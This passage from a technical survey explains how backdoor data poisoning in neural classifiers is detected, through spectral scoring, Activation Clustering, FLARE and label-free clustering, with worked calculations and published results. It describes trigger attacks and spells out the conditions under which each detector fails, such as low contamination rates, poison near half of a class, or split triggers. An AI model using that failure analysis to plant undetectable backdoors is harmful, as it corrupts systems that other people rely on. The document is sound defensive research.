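If the gap adds enough variance, v points along it. The clean centre then has a score of ε²|Δ|² and the poisoned centre a score of (1 - ε)²|Δ|². The length of the gap cancels in their ratio:

poisoned centre's score / clean centre's score = ((1 - ε) / ε)²

The mean of the six signs is 14.5, so the genuine centre at 11.5 scores 3² = 9 and the stickered centre at 20.5 scores 6² = 36. The second score is four times the first, which matches the formula for ε = 1/3.

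Individual samples scatter around their centres, so the scores of the two groups overlap more than this ratio suggests. The last two columns of the table assume normally distributed groups with a gap of five standard deviations (own calculation). Poisoned samples are the positives in the AUC.

| Contamination ε | Ratio of the centres' scores | Ratio of average scores | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/11 | 100 | 18 | 0.998 |
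| 1/3 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.88 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

At ε = 1/2, the two centres are equally far from the class mean, on opposite sides. Squaring the projection removes its sign, so the score cannot separate the groups, however far apart they are. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, Tamang (2026) measured AUCs of 0.934, 0.811 and 0.545 at these three levels on CIFAR-10. The paper does not explain the last value, but the ratio predicts it.

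When ε is above one half, the order reverses and the clean centre scores higher than the poisoned centre. In Khan and Abusaqer's 20% setting, ε is about two thirds, so the poisoned centre would have about a quarter of the clean centre's score and the method would remove clean images first (own calculation).

Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the method works. If neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, ε is below one half, and

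|Δ|² ≥ 6σ² / ε

then some cut-off on the unsquared distance along v leaves less than a share ε of the clean samples above it and less than a share ε of the poisoned samples below it. For 150 poisoned samples in 1,000, the gap must be at least 6.3 standard deviations, and for 10 in 1,000 it must be 24.5. Even then the guarantee is modest. In the first case it permits up to 127 clean samples above the cut-off and 22 poisoned ones below it (own calculation). But it makes no assumption about the shape of the two groups beyond their variance. Normally distributed groups separate at much smaller gaps, as the table shows.

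### When does k-means prefer the poison split?

When a class is split into groups, its total variance is the variance within the groups plus the variance between their centres. k-means minimises the variance within groups, so the best split has the most variance between centres. Splitting the class into clean and poisoned samples removes ε(1 - ε)|Δ|² from the variance within groups, which is the term that the gap between their means added to the covariance.

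The algorithm could also ignore the poison and cut the whole class through the middle. If a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is split at its mean, the average of each half lies √(2/π)σ, or about 0.80σ, from the cut. The cut therefore removes 2/π of the variance in that direction, or 64%. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, show that this is the best possible split of a single normal cloud when the cut runs across its most variable direction. With λ for the variance in that direction, the poison split beats this cut when

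ε(1 - ε)|Δ|² > (2/π)λ

If the spread is the same in all directions and the gap is five standard deviations, the condition becomes ε(1 - ε) > 0.0255. So ε must exceed about 2.6%, or 26 samples in a class of 1,000 (own approximation).

The true threshold is higher, because k-means can also split the class in a third way. It can separate the samples along the direction from clean to poisoned but put the boundary inside the clean cloud, which groups some clean samples with the poison. A numerical check with normal distributions suggests that this kind of split is optimal until ε reaches about 4.1% (own calculation).

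The change at that point is abrupt. With 30 poisoned samples among 1,000, the best split puts all 30 in a group with about 310 clean ones, so anyone inspecting that group would find mostly genuine speed-limit signs. With 50 poisoned samples, the best split puts them in a group with only about ten clean ones (own calculation).

A wider gap lowers the threshold. By the simple formula, ε must exceed 0.6% for a gap of ten standard deviations and 7.7% for a gap of three. Below 1.6 standard deviations, no amount of poison is enough, because ε(1 - ε) never exceeds 1/4 (own approximation).

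Tran and colleagues' published figures imply a gap of roughly five standard deviations between the poisoned and clean images in two of their attacks. The poisoned images moved the mean of the bird class by 6.2 units and that of the cat class by 7.3. This shift equals the gap between the poisoned and clean means multiplied by the poisoned fraction of the class, so the gaps were about 68 and 81 units, or 4.0 and 5.6 times the standard deviation of the clean class in its most variable direction (own calculation, assuming 500 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones). Both attacks used simple triggers in one type of network, and a different attack could produce a much smaller gap.

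Even without an attacker, k-means can fail to separate a small group of distant points. Keefe and Marron (2023), in *Powerful significance testing for unbalanced clusters*, generated an elongated cloud of 60 points with two outliers some distance away. Separating the outliers left 67% of the total squared distance within the groups, while cutting the cloud in two left 43%, so k-means, which minimizes that distance, cut the cloud. They saw the same problem in gene measurements from 551 kidney tumours, three of which lay visibly apart. With k = 2, k-means did not isolate those three, and with k = 3 it divided a large group instead.

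Keefe and Marron's remedy is to divide each group's squared distances by a power of the group's size, which gives small groups more influence. The weighting should not be too strong, because the strongest one they tried tended to separate one or two outliers from the rest, whatever the structure of the data.

### What each assumption does

The calculations assume that the poisoned samples form one compact group, which puts all the extra variance in a single direction. If 10% of a class is poisoned and the gap is five standard deviations, the poison adds 2.25 to the variance along the gap. If the same poison forms two equal groups, each five standard deviations from the clean centre but in directions at right angles, the largest increase in any direction is 1.25 (own calculation). Splitting the poison into more groups weakens the signal further. Random label errors are an extreme case because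 mislabelled signs from many classes share neither a trigger nor a source, so they may not form a group at all. An attacker can deliberately create a similar effect by using several triggers.

The gap between the groups must be large compared with the spread within each group, partly because every formula uses the square of the gap, so halving the gap has the same effect as dividing ε(1 - ε) by four. A smaller gap also puts more samples on the wrong side of the split. Even when the groups are equally large and the cut lies exactly halfway between their centres, it misplaces about 16% of each group if the gap is two standard deviations and 0.6% if it is five (own calculation). A defender cannot control the attack but chooses the features, and so has some influence on the ratio of gap to spread.

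For these methods to identify the poison, its share of the class must be neither tiny nor close to one half. A tiny share adds too little variance to determine the spectral direction or the k-means split, even if every poisoned sample lies far from the clean ones. Near one half, the spectral score fails. K-means should still separate the poisoned samples easily, because that split removes the most variance when the two groups are equal in size. But group size then doesn't show which one is poisoned.

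The spectral method also assumes that clean samples vary about equally in all directions, but real features often don't. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that the features often vary little in the direction that separates the poison, while the clean samples vary much more in other directions. Step 3 of the spectral method then picks the wrong direction, and the poisoned samples don't stand out along it.

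With 125 poisoned images beside 5,000 clean ones and a gap of five standard deviations between the two groups, the variance along the gap rises only from 1 to 1.59. Any other direction in which the standard deviation is just 1.27 times as large will have more variance (own calculation). Hayase and colleagues report that the original method failed on CIFAR-10 at about this number of poisoned images, although the backdoor still worked 63% of the time.

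k-means is vulnerable in the same way, because λ in its condition is the variance of the most variable direction. If the standard deviation there is twice that along the gap, the threshold rises from 2.6% to 11.5%, and if it is four times as large, k-means never prefers the poison split (own approximation).

Hayase and colleagues correct for unequal spread by whitening the features, which means rescaling them so that the clean samples have a variance of 1 in every direction. The gap is then the only source of extra variance. But the defender doesn't know which samples are clean, and whitening with the covariance of the whole class would erase the signal, because it sets the total variance to 1 in every direction, including along the gap.

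They therefore estimate the clean covariance with a robust method, which is designed to stay accurate when a limited share of the samples is corrupt. The method's guarantee requires far more samples than they had, since their networks produced 4,096 features per image and each class had only about 5,000 images. So they first reduce the features to a smaller number of directions. If they keep too few, they may discard the direction that separates the poisoned samples, but the estimate becomes unreliable if they keep too many.

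The model also treats the clean samples as a single cloud, but a class can have natural subgroups, such as speed-limit signs photographed by day and by night. A subgroup with share ε and gap Δ adds the same term to the covariance as a poisoned group would. Chen and colleagues' argument about training suggests that the gaps between natural subgroups will be smaller, because training never required the network to separate them. This is a claim about how networks usually learn, and it does not follow from the algebra.

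## How does clustering the samples of one class expose the poison?

Activation Clustering, a method by Chen and colleagues, splits each class into two clusters and checks whether either looks poisoned. Most later work on clustering defences builds on it.

Earlier defences evaluated training samples by their effect on a classifier's performance. Chen and colleagues point out that this does not work for backdoors, because the defender has no samples with the trigger and so cannot measure the damage. The earlier approach also requires a lot of retraining, whereas Activation Clustering needs only one trained network to produce its clusters. It has six steps.

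1. Train a network on the untrusted data, including any poison.
2. Run all the training samples through the trained network and record the activations of its last hidden layer.
3. Separate the activations by class.
4. Reduce the activations in each class to ten numbers per sample.
5. Split each class into two clusters with k-means.
6. Judge whether either cluster is poisoned. If so, remove or relabel its samples and retrain.

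### From activations to clusters

On MNIST, Chen and colleagues detected more of the poison when they used the last hidden layer alone. They suggest that early layers respond to low-level features, which have little to do with poisoning and may only add noise.

The reduction to ten numbers is necessary because k-means relies on distances, which become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. Chen and colleagues used independent component analysis (ICA), which describes each sample by a few components that vary as independently as possible. It worked better than principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions with the most variance. Six, ten and fourteen components gave roughly equal results.

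ICA's advantage over PCA may come from rescaling, a side effect of the method. FastICA, a common ICA algorithm, keeps the directions with the most variance, rescales them to equal variance and then rotates them. Rotation does not change distances, so only the rescaling can affect the clusters that k-means finds (my inference, assuming that Chen and colleagues used FastICA).

Rescaling stops a harmless but very variable direction from attracting the k-means cut. It would ruin the spectral method, which looks only for extra variance, but k-means can still find two tight groups. After rescaling, the poison split beats a cut through the middle of the clean cloud if it removes more than 2/π of the variance along the gap:

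ε(1 - ε)|Δ|² / (σ² + ε(1 - ε)|Δ|²) > 2/π

Here the gap |Δ| and the spread σ within each group are the values before rescaling. For a gap of five standard deviations, ε must exceed about 7.6% (own approximation). Without rescaling, the earlier thresholds were 2.6% for equal spread and 11.5% when the widest direction had twice the standard deviation. So rescaling lowers the threshold when the clean samples vary much more in some directions than in others, and raises it otherwise.

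Chen and colleagues also tried clustering with DBSCAN, Gaussian mixture models and affinity propagation, but found k-means the most effective in speed and accuracy.

### Given labels or predicted labels?

In the third step, the paper's text separates the activations by label, but its pseudocode groups them by the class that the network predicts for each sample. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), which describes IBM's open-source implementation, repeats both versions. The patent *Automatically determining whether an activation cluster contains poisonous data* uses the labels of the training data.

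Grouping samples by given label and grouping them by predicted label produce the same groups if the network reproduces every training label, but not if it has failed to fit some of the false ones. Suppose the network classifies 135 of the 150 stickered stop signs as speed limits and the other 15 as stop signs. Grouping by given label keeps all 150 together, while grouping by prediction puts those 15 with the genuine stop signs, where they are probably too few to form a cluster. A search of the predicted "speed limit" class could then find at most 90% of the poison.

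Whether to group samples by given label or by prediction matters more when labels are flipped without a trigger. A network whose training is stopped early often predicts the true class of a mislabelled sample. Grouping by prediction would put that sample in its true class, where it looks ordinary, although the defender could still notice that the prediction and the label disagree. It would also add samples the network misclassifies to each class, and these could form a cluster that contains no poison. Grouping by the given label is therefore safer for this search.

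### Three ways to judge a cluster

Because k-means always returns two clusters, the defender still has to check whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues propose three tests for this.

The test that needs the least computation compares cluster sizes. If k-means separates the poison correctly, the poisoned cluster's share of the class is about ε, whereas clean classes tend to split more evenly. A defender who guesses that an attacker could have poisoned at most 20% of a class would treat any cluster with less than 20% of the class as poisoned.

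The second test uses the silhouette score, which should be higher when the class really contains two groups. If the score exceeds a threshold, the defender treats the smaller cluster as the poison, assuming that poison makes up less than half of the class. Ideally, the defender sets the threshold by measuring the silhouette score on trusted data. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 for defenders who have no trusted data.

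The third test, exclusionary reclassification, trains a new network without the suspect cluster and then has it classify the samples in that cluster. The score is

score = l / p

where l is the number of samples that the new network assigns to their given label, and p is the number that it assigns to the most common other class. Chen and colleagues consider the cluster poisoned if the score is below a threshold, by default 1.

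Suppose the suspect cluster contains the 150 stickered stop signs. The new network was trained without any stickered signs labeled "speed limit", so it has to rely on the rest of the image. If it classifies 140 of them as stop signs, 6 as warnings and 4 as speed limits, the score is 4/140, or 0.03. For a cluster of 400 genuine speed-limit signs, it might classify 360 as speed limits, 30 as warnings and 10 as stop signs, for a score of 12.

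This test depends on k-means having caught most of the poison. If many stickered signs are outside the cluster, the new network can learn the backdoor again and classify the suspects as speed limits, so they will wrongly pass as clean. The test also depends on the poisoned samples having false labels. A new network may well assign clean-label poison to its given label, because that label is correct, and the test would then miss it even if k-means had isolated it. Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022) found in *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering* that Activation Clustering detects clean-label attacks well, although their own method, which clusters maps of the pixels that influenced each prediction, did better.

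### The experiments

Chen and colleagues first tested the method on MNIST. They added a trigger to some images by inverting a few pixels in the bottom right corner, and labelled each of these images as the next digit, so a 3 with the trigger was labelled 4 and a 9 was labelled 0. Every class therefore contained poison, at a contamination of 10%. They trained a small convolutional network on this data, clustered its activations and used exclusionary reclassification to identify the poisoned cluster in each class.

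The detection F1 was 99.96% over all ten digits, and nearly the same at contamination rates of 15% and 33%. A comparison experiment used the same reduction and clustering on the raw pixels.

| Clustered data | Contamination | Accuracy | Detection F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 10% | 99.97% | 99.96% |
| Raw pixels | 10% | 58.6% | 15.8% |
| Raw pixels | 33% | 90.8% | 86.4% |

With raw pixels and 10% poison, the detection F1 was below 1% for four of the ten digits. In those classes, the cluster marked as poison contained a large part of the class but almost none of the poison (own calculation), so k-means had evidently split the digits by something else, perhaps handwriting style. Detection improved at 33% poison, which is consistent with the theory, since ε(1 - ε) rises from 0.09 to 0.22. Clustering raw pixels can therefore find poison in a simple dataset when there is a lot of it,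 but clustering activations works with much less.

The traffic signs came from LISA, a collection of video frames from a moving car. Chen and colleagues cut out the signs, sorted them into five classes and repeated Gu and colleagues' Post-it attack on stop signs. The detection F1 was 100% at both 33% and 15% poison. At 10% or less, they could not get the network to learn the backdoor, so the experiment does not show how well the method detects small amounts of poison on signs.

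They then made the problem harder by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, "7+", to test whether k-means would split a varied class along its natural divisions instead of separating the poison. They also drew the poison for some classes from two or three other classes, to test whether poison from several sources would break up into several groups.

| Source of the poison | Target class | Detection F1 |
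|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7+ | 99.78% |
| 7+ | 0 | 99.95% |
| 7, 8 and 9 as separate classes | 0 | 99.9% |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 7+ | 99.68% |
| Stop signs and speed limits | Warning signs | 100% |

The warning signs are perhaps the most realistic case, because that class naturally includes many kinds of sign, such as those for pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and traffic lights. These results support the claim that a network trained to give varied samples the same label separates them less strongly than it separates the poison.

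The last dataset consisted of film reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes, which a network had to classify as positive or negative. Chen and colleagues added a trigger, the signature "-travelerthehorse", to the end of some positive reviews, labelled them negative and put them into the training set. The detection F1 was again 100%.

The negative class of 5,277 reviews split into clusters of 4,798 and 479, so the smaller one held 9.1% of the class. Chen and colleagues summarised each cluster with latent Dirichlet allocation, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. The main words in the large cluster included "bad" and "dull", while those in the small one included "good", "fun" and the planted signature. One review in the small cluster read "Best indie of the year, so far -travelerthehorse". A defender who reads a few such reviews learns that they are mislabelled and what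 the trigger is, and can then search the rest of the data for it.

For images, Chen and colleagues suggest looking at a mosaic of thumbnails from each cluster, or at the average of its images. The mosaic for the poisoned speed-limit cluster clearly showed stop signs with Post-it notes. Checking clusters this way is much less work than inspecting samples one at a time, because the clustering has already grouped the suspicious ones.

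Contamination was at least about 9% in all of these experiments, above the rough threshold of 7.6% for a gap of five standard deviations. The near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence that clustering would catch attacks with only a few poisoned samples in a class.

### Which test worked best?

To measure false alarms as well as detections, Chen and colleagues applied all three tests to ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version. The contamination was 15% for the digits and the speed limits, 30% for the warning signs and about 9% for the reviews. Each cell in this table gives the value for the poisoned version first and the clean version second.

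| Class | Share of smaller cluster | Silhouette | Reclassification score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 15% / 47% | 0.21 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 15.18 |
| Digit 1 | 15% / 42% | 0.33 / 0.11 | 0 / 8.92 |
| Digit 2 | 15% / 43% | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 8.35 |
| Digit 3 | 15% / 44% | 0.21 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 6.49 |
| Digit 4 | 15% / 30% | 0.22 / 0.09 | 0 / 15.47 |
| Digit 5 | 15% / 37% | 0.16 / 0.08 | 0 / 9.40 |
| Digits 7+ | 15% / 30% | 0.15 / 0.11 | 0.01 / 23.74 |
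| Speed limits | 15% / 37% | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.13 / 3.54 |
| Warning signs | 29% / 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0 / 5.83 |
| Negative reviews | 9% / 44% | 0.30 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 315.5 |

The silhouette is the weakest of the three. Chen and colleagues write that it was consistently higher for a poisoned class than for the same class without poison, but for warning signs both values are 0.09. For the digit 2, the silhouette is 0.10 with poison and 0.08 without. A threshold of 0.10 would raise false alarms on three clean classes, each with a silhouette of 0.11, and still miss the poisoned warning signs. A threshold of 0.12 would raise no false alarms but miss both the warning signs and the digit 2, and 0.15 would also miss the speed limits (own calculation). Trusted data would not help with the warning signs, because their silhouette is the same with and without poison.

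Clustering separated the warning signs perfectly, with a detection F1 of 100%, so the problem is the silhouette score. Over ten components, ordinary variation makes up most of the distance between any two samples, whether or not they share a cluster. Even a single normally distributed cloud with ten equally variable components scores between 0.06 and 0.07 when cut in half (own approximation), close to the clean values in the table.

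Heavier poisoning can also lower the silhouette. If ICA rescales the total variance along the gap to 1, then ε(1 - ε)|Δ|² cannot exceed 1, so the gap |Δ| is at most 2.8 at 15% contamination and 2.2 at 30% (own calculation). The other nine components keep their full spread. This may partly explain why the warning signs, with 30% poison, scored so low.

Cluster size does better in this table, but it barely separates the poisoned warning signs from the clean classes. The poisoned cluster held 29% of the warning-sign class, while the smaller clusters of the clean digit 4 and the clean 7+ class held 30% of theirs. A limit of 20% would have raised no false alarms and found the poison in every class except the warning signs. To catch those too without a false alarm, the defender would have had to set the limit between 29% and 30%.

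The reclassification scores separate poisoned classes from clean ones by a much wider margin. The highest score for a poisoned class is 0.13 and the lowest for a clean one is 3.54, so the default threshold of 1 is correct in all twenty cases. The test also indicates where the poison came from. In nine of the ten poisoned classes, the new network assigned at least 90% of the excluded samples to their source class. For the speed limits, it assigned only 45% to the source class, but almost none to the given label. Chen and colleagues concluded that exclusionary reclassification was the best automatic test.

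Some of the published scores do not match the percentages beside them. For the clean warning signs, for example, the new network assigned 100% of the excluded samples to their label, but a score of 5.83 would require about 17% to have gone to one other class (own calculation). The discrepancies are too small to change any verdict. The new network also misclassified 43% of the excluded samples for the clean digit 5, probably because its training data contained no 5s written that way. The score stayed high because no single wrong class received many of them. A clean subgroup that closely resembles one other class could score much lower.

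The main drawback of exclusionary reclassification is the extra training it requires. With ten classes and two clusters in each, testing every cluster separately means training 20 more networks. A defender can reduce this work by using cluster size to pick suspect clusters and retraining only for those.

### What the software does

Popular implementations mostly rely on the tests that need less computation. Nicolae and colleagues list cluster size, the distance between clusters and their cohesiveness as the tests in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. According to the toolbox's current documentation (*art.defences.detector.poison*), exclusionary reclassification is an optional second check on suspicious clusters and is off by default. The documentation for two other research toolkits, trojanvision (*training_filtering*) and BackdoorBench (*defense.ac*), does not list it among their tests.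 Published results for "Activation Clustering" may therefore come from a weaker version than the one Chen and colleagues recommended.

By default, trojanvision reduces the activations to ten components with FastICA and flags a cluster if the silhouette is above 0.1 and the cluster contains less than 35% of its class's samples. On the ten classes in the table, these settings would miss the poisoned warning signs and wrongly flag 30% of the clean 7+ class (own calculation). The poisoned digit 2 would be a borderline case.

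*SCRUB-FL*, a defence from 2026, treats the smaller cluster in every class as suspicious without first checking whether the class contains poison. In the clean classes in the table, the smaller cluster has 40% of the samples on average (own calculation), so deleting it would waste a lot of good data. *SCRUB-FL* instead uses the flagged samples to train another network. Other studies found the silhouette unreliable. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), many clean sets scored higher than sets that contained backdoor samples.

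### Repairing the model

Once the defender has identified the poison, they can delete it and train a new network from scratch. Chen and colleagues propose a faster repair, in which the defender relabels the poisoned samples with their source class and continues training the existing network on those samples alone. A stop sign with a sticker is then labelled "stop", so the backdoor's trigger now appears with the correct label.

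On MNIST, this repair took 14 epochs (passes through the training samples), while training from scratch on the full dataset took 80. Each repair epoch also covers fewer samples, because it includes only the relabelled ones. If these make up a third of the data, the repair processes about 17 times fewer samples than training from scratch (own calculation).

Chen and colleagues tested a network trained with 33% poison before and after the repair, using images with and without the trigger. The average error over the ten digits fell from 33.3% to 0.7% (own calculation from the published values for each digit). The error before the repair is what we would expect if about a third of the test images carried the trigger and the network got nearly all of those wrong. After the repair, no digit had an error above 1.6%, so the network classified both kinds of image well.

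Relabelling depends more than deletion on the earlier steps being correct. If the defender mistakes a clean cluster for a poisoned one, deletion loses some good samples, but relabelling gives them false labels and so poisons the data again. Relabelling can also produce false labels when the poison comes from several source classes. The poisoned cluster in the warning class contained both stop signs and speed limit signs, so a single new label for the whole cluster would be wrong for one of the two groups. The defender could avoid this by giving each sample the class that the retrained network predicts for it (own suggestion).

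## Which features should be clustered, and how can they be tuned without trusted labels?

Activation Clustering clusters samples by their last-hidden-layer activations, which alone may not separate poisoned samples from clean ones. Training tends to shrink differences within a class, including the difference between a real speed-limit sign and a stickered stop sign labeled as one. But a defender who avoids the trained classifier may miss the sticker, which may stand out only in a network that has learned to respond to it.

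The length of training matters too. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) tracked attack success over the first ten epochs of training on CIFAR-10. When all the poisoned images carried one target label, attack success quickly approached 100%. In an all-to-all attack, which relabels each poisoned image as the next class in the list, attack success stayed below the accuracy on clean images. In an untargeted attack, which assigns random false labels, it could be close to zero. Features from a briefly trained network could therefore miss the trigger in the last two attacks (own inference).

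### Combining several layers

Hou and colleagues also plotted the features of poisoned and clean images at five depths of an 18-layer network. With a patch trigger and an all-to-all attack, the two groups were separated in the shallow and middle layers but less so in the deeper ones. With WaNet, which warps the image slightly instead of adding a patch, most layers showed no clear separation. No single layer worked for every attack, so their method, FLARE, uses all the layers.

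1. Train a network on the untrusted data and run every training image through it. Each layer outputs a set of feature maps, which are grids of activations that respond to one pattern each.
2. Rate how usual each activation is, using the mean and variance that the network has stored for that map. Keep only the most unusual value in each map, whether it is high or low.
3. Join these values across all layers and compress them with UMAP, an algorithm that reduces the number of features while trying to keep neighbouring samples together.
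4. Split the whole dataset in two with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm based on density, and treat the more stable cluster as the poison.

HDBSCAN starts with all samples in one group and gradually raises the density that a group must have to stay together. It measures density, λ, as one divided by the distance from a sample to one of its near neighbours. FLARE defines the stability of a cluster as

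stability = λ just before the cluster breaks up - λ when it first appears

Suppose a clean cluster and a poisoned cluster both appear at a distance of 2, where λ is 0.5. The clean cluster splits into smaller groups at a distance of 1, where λ is 1, so its stability is 0.5. The poisoned samples share a trigger and lie close together, so they stay in one cluster until a distance of 0.25, where λ is 4. That cluster's stability is 3.5, so FLARE identifies it as the poisoned one.

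HDBSCAN usually measures a cluster's stability by adding up its samples' contributions, which favours large clusters. In this example, with 45,000 clean images and 5,000 poisoned ones, the sum could reach 22,500 for the clean cluster and only 17,500 for the poisoned one (own calculation). Hou and colleagues dropped the sum for this reason.

FLARE clusters the whole dataset at once, so clean images may also separate by class. The deepest layers cause most of this, because they specialise in telling classes apart. FLARE therefore starts with all the layers and repeatedly removes the last one, clustering the data again after each removal. Each time, it checks the stability of the larger cluster and of its subgroups down to a set depth. It stops when one of these stabilities exceeds a threshold, which suggests that the clean images now group together. In one test, FLARE wrongly flagged 20.15%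 of the clean images without this step and none with it.

The table compares FLARE with Activation Clustering on CIFAR-10 when 10% of all images are poisoned. Each cell gives the share of poisoned images found, followed by the share of clean images wrongly removed.

| Attack | Activation Clustering | FLARE |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, one target class | 99.54% / 0.00% | 100% / 0.00% |
| Blended pattern, one target class | 0.00% / 6.08% | 100% / 0.02% |
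| Clean-label | 0.00% / 7.40% | 100% / 0.00% |
| Patch, all-to-all | 0.04% / 10.02% | 100% / 0.00% |
| Patch, untargeted | 0.66% / 9.94% | 100% / 0.00% |
| WaNet, untargeted | 0.30% / 9.90% | 80.52% / 0.10% |

The test conditions partly explain these poor results for last-layer features. With one target class, 5,000 poisoned images join about 5,000 clean ones, so ε is about one half, and a rule that removes the smaller cluster can easily pick the wrong one. In the clean-label attack, the 5,000 poisoned images make up the entire target class, so clustering within that class has no clean images to separate from them (own calculations).

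In the all-to-all attack, Activation Clustering removed almost no poison and about 4,500 clean images, roughly the number in one class. The retrained model's accuracy fell from 92.7% to 82.8%, as it would if one of the ten classes were missing from the training data. K-means may have separated the poison in that class perfectly, and the defence then removed the wrong cluster (own inference). The comparison therefore tests the rule for choosing which cluster to remove as much as it tests the features.

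FLARE's stability threshold is also hard to tune without trusted labels. Hou and colleagues varied it on five attacks in which they knew which images were poisoned. Values from 0.01 to 0.03 worked almost perfectly. At 0.04, FLARE wrongly flagged 34% of the clean images in a clean-label attack, and at 0.05 it also flagged 41% of the clean images in an all-to-all attack. Their default of 0.02 is well inside the safe range for these datasets, but a defender with different data wouldn't know where that range ends.

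An independent test by Han and colleagues was much less favourable to FLARE. They ran it against four clean-label backdoors that each poisoned 10% of one CIFAR-10 class, or 1% of the dataset. FLARE cut attack success to between 5% and 10%, but it discarded so much training data that the retrained models' accuracy fell from about 95% to between 46% and 55%. Activation Clustering kept accuracy above 90% against all four attacks but stopped only one. Hou and colleagues had tested FLARE on different attacks and at higher poisoning rates, from 2% to 10%.

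### Learning features without labels

If the labels are suspect, a defender can train the feature extractor without them. A stickered stop sign mislabeled as a speed limit sign should then lie near other stop signs, because the training never used the false label.

In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification*, Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2023) tried this on 85,511 one-second recordings in 12 classes. Ten of the classes are command words such as "left" and "stop", one is silence and background noise, and one is assorted other words. The attacker added a quiet hand clap to 10% of the recordings in the class of assorted words and labelled them "left".

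The defence learns features without labels using DINO, which trains two networks on differently distorted versions of the same recording. The student network learns to match the outputs of the teacher network, whose parameters are a running average of the student's. Thebaud and colleagues then ran k-means with 1,000 clusters on the entire dataset and discarded every recording whose label differed from the most common one in its cluster.

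This test differs from splitting one class in two. Suppose a cluster contains 80 stop signs, 72 labelled "stop" and 8 with stickers labelled "speed limit". The majority label is "stop", so the defence discards the 8. This doesn't require deciding whether a whole class is poisoned, and it can work when poisoned samples outnumber clean ones with the same label. In the speech attack, about 5,400 poisoned recordings and 3,577 genuine ones were labelled "left", so ε was 0.60 (own calculation). Activation Clustering removed only 4.23% of the poison there, along with 24.39% of the clean data.

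Thebaud and colleagues tried between 12 and 10,000 clusters and found that using more removed less poison but also less clean data. With few clusters, different words share a cluster and the defence removes the less common ones. With 10,000, a cluster has fewer than nine recordings on average, so a few poisoned ones can form the majority (own inference). The results levelled off at around 1,000 clusters, where the defence removed 99.78% of the poison (99.57% in the study's results table) and 7.42% of the clean data. Attack success fell from 99.75% to 1.72%.

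Thebaud and colleagues also added a second pass. They used the surviving recordings to find the directions that best separate the labels, then clustered the whole dataset again along those directions. The loss of clean data fell to 5.50%. On data with no poison, the two-pass defence still discarded 5.45%, because some clean recordings always land among recordings of another word.

If the defender assumes that the attacker targeted only one class and removes recordings only from the class with the most suspects, the loss drops to 0.26%. But the filter can select the wrong class, as it did when the poison came from the word "no", a much smaller source class. Attack success then stayed at 97.53%.

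When the clap was played at 50% of its volume instead of 10%, the defence removed only 0.02% of the poison. The louder clap probably dominated the features, so the poisoned recordings formed separate clusters in which "left" was the majority label (own inference). Features learned without labels can therefore still represent the trigger. A conspicuous trigger should help a search within one class, but it makes a test based on majority labels fail.

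Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Just a little human intelligence feedback!*, use far fewer clusters and a little human work. Their method, LABOR, groups the data into as many clusters as there are classes, without using the labels. A person looks at a few samples from each cluster and names the cluster. LABOR then removes every sample whose cluster name differs from the prediction of a classifier trained on the given labels.

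Naming a cluster takes little effort. If a share p of a cluster belongs to its main class and the person inspects n samples, the chance that more than half of them show that class is

P = sum over k > n/2 of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 - p)^(n - k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With p = 0.8 and n = 15, this is 99.6%. For ten classes, 150 quick judgements would do.

Filtering with imperfect clusters also removes clean data. Luo and colleagues planted 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, where 82.5% of the images landed in the right cluster. LABOR removed 5,253 images, of which at least 4,753 were clean, or 9.6% of the clean data (own calculation). Attack success fell from 99.67% to 11.70%, while accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 92.7%. They say that LABOR does not work on clean-label poison, whose content matches its label. The same limit applies to the majority test.

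Neither study split a single class using label-free features, so the following two predictions are untested. Such a split should in principle separate the poison when it comes from one source class, because stop signs labelled "speed limit" would differ from genuine speed-limit signs in content as well as in having a sticker. With nine source classes, the poison could scatter into nine small groups.

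### Does tuning for classification improve detection?

Each of these methods has settings, such as the number of layers, the number of clusters or the length of training. Developers often rely on classification scores to choose them, but macro F1 is unsuitable because it doesn't measure how samples lie within a class. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) write in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* that people generally assume optimising a classifier indirectly improves the detection of wrong labels. They cite a counterexample in which raising and lowering the learning rate in cycles greatly improved detection, although classification performance could stay the same.

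Pickler and colleagues instead use a detection tuning set, a small part of the training data for which someone has recorded whether each given label is right or wrong. A defender can measure detection on this set and choose the settings that do best. The researchers tried sets of 1%, 5% and 10% of the training data. Preliminary experiments had suggested that larger sets brought little improvement, and the researchers note that the extra labour would often be better spent on correcting flagged samples.

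When each method could flag exactly as many samples as there were wrong labels, tuning made little difference to how many wrong labels most methods missed. The main exception was CTRL, which searches within classes. It runs k-means on the samples that share a label, based on how each sample's loss (the error that training tries to reduce) changed over time, and treats the labels in the highest-loss cluster as wrong. On CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with real annotation errors, CTRL missed 44.5% of the wrong labels with its default settings. A tuning set of 1% cut this to 26.2%, but a simpler method that averages the network's predictions over all of training missed 23.3% without tuning.

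Tuning on a very small set could make detection worse. On a table of mushroom measurements with 5,898 training samples, tuning on a 1% set raised the share of wrong labels that one method missed from 0.2% to 12.3%. A set that size has about 59 samples and perhaps 12 wrong labels (own calculation), which is too few to choose among as many as 1,250 settings.

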